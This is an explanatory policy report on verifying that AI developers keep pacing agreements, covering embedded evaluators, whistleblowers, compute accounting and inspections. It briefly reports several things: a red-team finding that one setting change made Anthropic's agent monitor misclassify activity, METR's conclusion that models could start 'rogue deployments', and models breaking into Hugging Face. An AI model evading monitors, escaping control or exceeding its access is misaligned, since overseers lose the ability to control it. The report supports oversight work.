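Most outside evaluators have tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm while only the company is using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can check by testing only the model.

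*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative. Independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, get access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to what its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers have. Bank supervisors and nuclear regulators already work in a similar way.

METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so it was much less likely to monitor that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

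Rein's work became part of METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, published in May, which also covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", small-scale operations pursuing the models' own goals. The report is about models evading their developers, but staff could exploit the same kind of weakness to hide a project from rival developers. The pilot is therefore some evidence that embedded evaluators can find such weaknesses, though it doesn't show how often they would detect a hidden project.

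The second attempt was an investigation at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days on site in July and August. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that the investigators delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Even evaluators with full access may miss a breach because there is too much material for them to read.

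### How far the pledges had gone by December 2026

Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. The six team members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

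Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in this tier.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors, each with its own terms:

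| Assessor | Team and time | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Most internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | At first, that run only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to |
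| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts | No publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, but OpenAI had not yet kept the promise Altman made. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.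 Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, which is much less than the employee-like access Altman promised, so OpenAI can satisfy the accord and still fall short of the pledge.

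OpenAI's four assessors are studying whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work. For an agreement on pace, the larger gap is that none of them has the task of finding a secret training run. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but a developer breaking the agreement would hide a different run. Charnock and colleagues mention checks on pacing commitments only as a possible later use.

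Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building assessments around specific claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. Under a pause, the claim could be that the developer has started no training run above the agreed limit since a given date. Evaluators would then have a reason to ask to see every run, including any the developer had not offered to show.

### Telling a rival without telling it everything

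An evaluator that finds a breach must also be able to report it in time. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government, so rivals would not hear of them directly.

If a finding waits three months for the next report, only nine months of the 12-month response window remain, and the monitoring rate needed to deter a breach rises from 0.032 to 0.043 findings a month. In month 24 of the pause, when the window is 5.7 months, the same delay raises the required rate from 0.067 to 0.14. An agreement should therefore let evaluators notify the other party at once, disclosing only that a breach has occurred and how serious it is.

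Current arrangements fall far short of this. Under its terms, Transluce reports its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is where a secret breach would happen. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which at least lets outsiders see the refusal.

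Developers have real secrets to protect. Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR, for example, also works for OpenAI. It keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so that even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Company laptops, checks on notes that leave the building and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor would further reduce the risk of leaks. Some US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

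Courts can also order the disclosure of evaluators' records. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI has particular reason to worry about this, because California sued it in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

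Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to join a voluntary pilot. In an agreement between rivals, however, it would let a developer expel inspectors just as they found a problem, so the parties should treat an expulsion as a warning sign.

### Whistleblower channels

Employees who work on a secret project know about it from the first day. If a breach needs n people and each independently has a small chance q of reporting it in any month, their reports would produce about n × q findings a month. With 50 people, a rate of 0.032 findings a month requires each person to have only a 0.064 per cent chance of reporting in any month, or less than 1 per cent a year.

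That estimate is optimistic, because a developer would choose its most loyal staff and the rest might all stay silent for the same reason. The rate also depends on how many people the project needs. If AI agents did most of the work and five people were enough, the same chance per person would give a rate of only 0.003.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases it studied at large US companies, more than auditors did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41 per cent. Both figures cover only frauds that came to light, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all fraud is detected.

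California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections might not cover an employee who reports a breach of a private agreement with a rival. But if the developer wrote the promise into its published safety framework, breaking it could violate the law, and staff who reported the breach would be better protected.

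Employees' reports can be mistaken, since an employee may see one unusual run without knowing that the agreement permits it. They can also reveal more than necessary. An evaluator bound to secrecy is a good recipient because it can check a report against the company's records before raising an alarm. But Apollo's terms would probably deter employees with complaints about the company. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

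### Accounting for computing power

A developer can silence its staff more easily than it can train a large model without chips, so accountants could check how it uses its chips. They could multiply the number of chips it owns and rents by the hours in a month, then compare the total with its records of training, research and customer use. Many unexplained chip-hours would suggest a hidden training run.

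Such accounts would often miss a small run. To extend the earlier example of an alarm trigger, suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the developer's computing power, and inspectors investigate any month in which 1.28 per cent or more is unexplained. Each month, they would have a 76 per cent chance of noticing a run that uses 2 per cent of the total, but only a 22 per cent chance of noticing one that uses 0.5 per cent, not much above the 10 per cent rate of false alarms. At a company with 200,000 chips, the smaller run would use 1,000 of them.

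Inspectors are more likely to detect a steady hidden run if they add up the unexplained amounts over a year, because random errors partly cancel out while the run's usage accumulates. With the same 10 per cent risk of a false alarm, but over the whole year, they would catch the smaller run 67 per cent of the time, though only after twelve months.

A developer's accounts of its chip use can balance even during a breach if it labels a forbidden training run as serving customers. The accounts also don't reveal a new research idea that needs few chips, and work by AI agents on the next model can look like any other internal use. Because the detailed figures are sensitive, rivals should receive only the verifier's conclusion.

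Methods proposed for international agreements could make the totals more reliable. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and tracking the chips from the factory onwards. Much of this would also work for agreements between companies, because suppliers and cloud providers can report to the same verifier. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would probably go untracked. That is tolerable if only enormous training runs are dangerous, but less so if a small secret project could give one of two closely matched companies the lead.

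Other parts of the plan depend on governments. National intelligence agencies would search for hidden data centres, and an international body would oversee chip production. Companies can't lawfully spy on each other in this way, but courts can order a company to produce records, which they can rarely do with a state.

### Inspecting a whole laboratory

The most intrusive option would let inspectors enter any part of a company, read any record and interview anyone, with little or no notice. They could compare the computing accounts with the source code and ask staff about any discrepancies. Such inspections might eventually reach the fourth assurance level.

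Broad inspection rights would expose almost everything a competitor would like to know. International nuclear inspectors have narrower rights. They visit agreed points within declared facilities, and the inspected state may send its own people along. Escorts and agreed limits would suit AI companies too, but inspecting only declared facilities would be too weak, since a developer can move a secret project to a subsidiary or a rented site. Inspectors would need a right to follow purchases, payments and staff to places the company had not listed.

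*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is a University of Oxford report on how states could check each other's compliance. The worry that such checks could expose military secrets also applies to a company that builds models for its government. Contracts and courts protect most other company secrets.

Because a whole-laboratory inspection reveals so much, it makes more sense as a response to a warning sign than as routine monitoring. For example, if there were an unexplained gap in the computing records, inspectors could check whether it was an error before either side resumed racing.

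### How to combine channels

If two channels find breaches independently, their monitoring rates add. Suppose embedded evaluators make 0.020 true findings a month and computing accounts make 0.015. The chance that both miss a breach for twelve months is

e^(−0.020 × 12) × e^(−0.015 × 12) = e^(−0.035 × 12) ≈ 66 per cent.

The combined rate of 0.035 is just above the required 0.032, although neither channel would be enough alone.

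The sum holds only for breaches that both channels can see. If the evaluators and the accountants both rely on the developer's own logs, a run that never enters the logs escapes both. A developer will choose the way of cheating that the channels cover worst, so the parties have to add up the rates separately for each one. In this illustration, cloud companies report their customers to the accountants, and complying pays 2.5:

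| Way of cheating | Evaluators | Computing accounts | Combined rate | Payoff from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled run on the company's own chips | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 2.45 |
| Forbidden research that needs few chips | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 | 2.73 |
| Run on servers rented through an affiliate | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 2.84 |

The developer would rent the servers even if the evaluators inside its offices were better. A whistleblower channel that added 0.017 to the detection rate for every way of cheating would raise the lowest rate from 0.015 to 0.032.

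Delays matter as well. If channel i reports d months after a finding, it has only w − d months in which to help. The parties then need

m₁ × (w − d₁) + m₂ × (w − d₂) ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] ≈ 0.383.

If the evaluators take one month to report and the accountants take three, the left side is 0.020 × 11 + 0.015 × 9 = 0.355, so the two channels that seemed sufficient no longer deter a breach.

False alarms also accumulate across channels. If each channel raises a false alarm about a compliant developer in 5 per cent of periods, at least one does so in almost 10 per cent. If only compliant developers face false alarms, deterrence requires about a 39 per cent chance of discovery, but the two channels together provide only 34 per cent, even without delays. Acting only when both raise an alarm would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the chance that both find a breach within a year is under 4 per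 cent. It is better to begin a graduated response when either channel raises an alarm.

All these rates are invented, and measuring real ones would take many trials. Suppose a developer hides ten harmless runs for up to six months each, and inspectors find two of them after three months on average. That is two findings in 54 months of hiding, or 0.037 a month. But with so few findings, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.005 to 0.13. Even if inspectors did equally well on 100 hidden runs, the range would be about 0.023 to 0.057, which still includes values too low to deter a breach. Parties should look for an estimate well above the minimum needed for deterrence.

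The table shows what is known about each instrument as a way to detect a deliberate secret breach by an AI developer. "None" means no measured value exists.

| Instrument | Monitoring rate | Detection lag | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | None; close to zero if the developer omits the breach | None; documents may never reveal it | None; silence is weak evidence unless disclosure is required |
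| Outside audits | None | None; findings can go out of date within days or weeks | None |
| Compliance reviews | None; 0.042 in the example of random visits | None; up to 12 months before the next annual review | None; vague rules make disputes likely |
| Embedded evaluators | None; the pilot found weaknesses, not breaches | None; quarterly reporting can add 3 months | None; AI-assisted analysis has been unreliable |
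| Whistleblower channels | None; fraud studies count only exposed cases | None | None |
| Accounting for computing power | None | None; at least until the next accounts | None; 10 per cent a month in the example |
| Whole-laboratory inspection | None | None; depends on notice and access | None |
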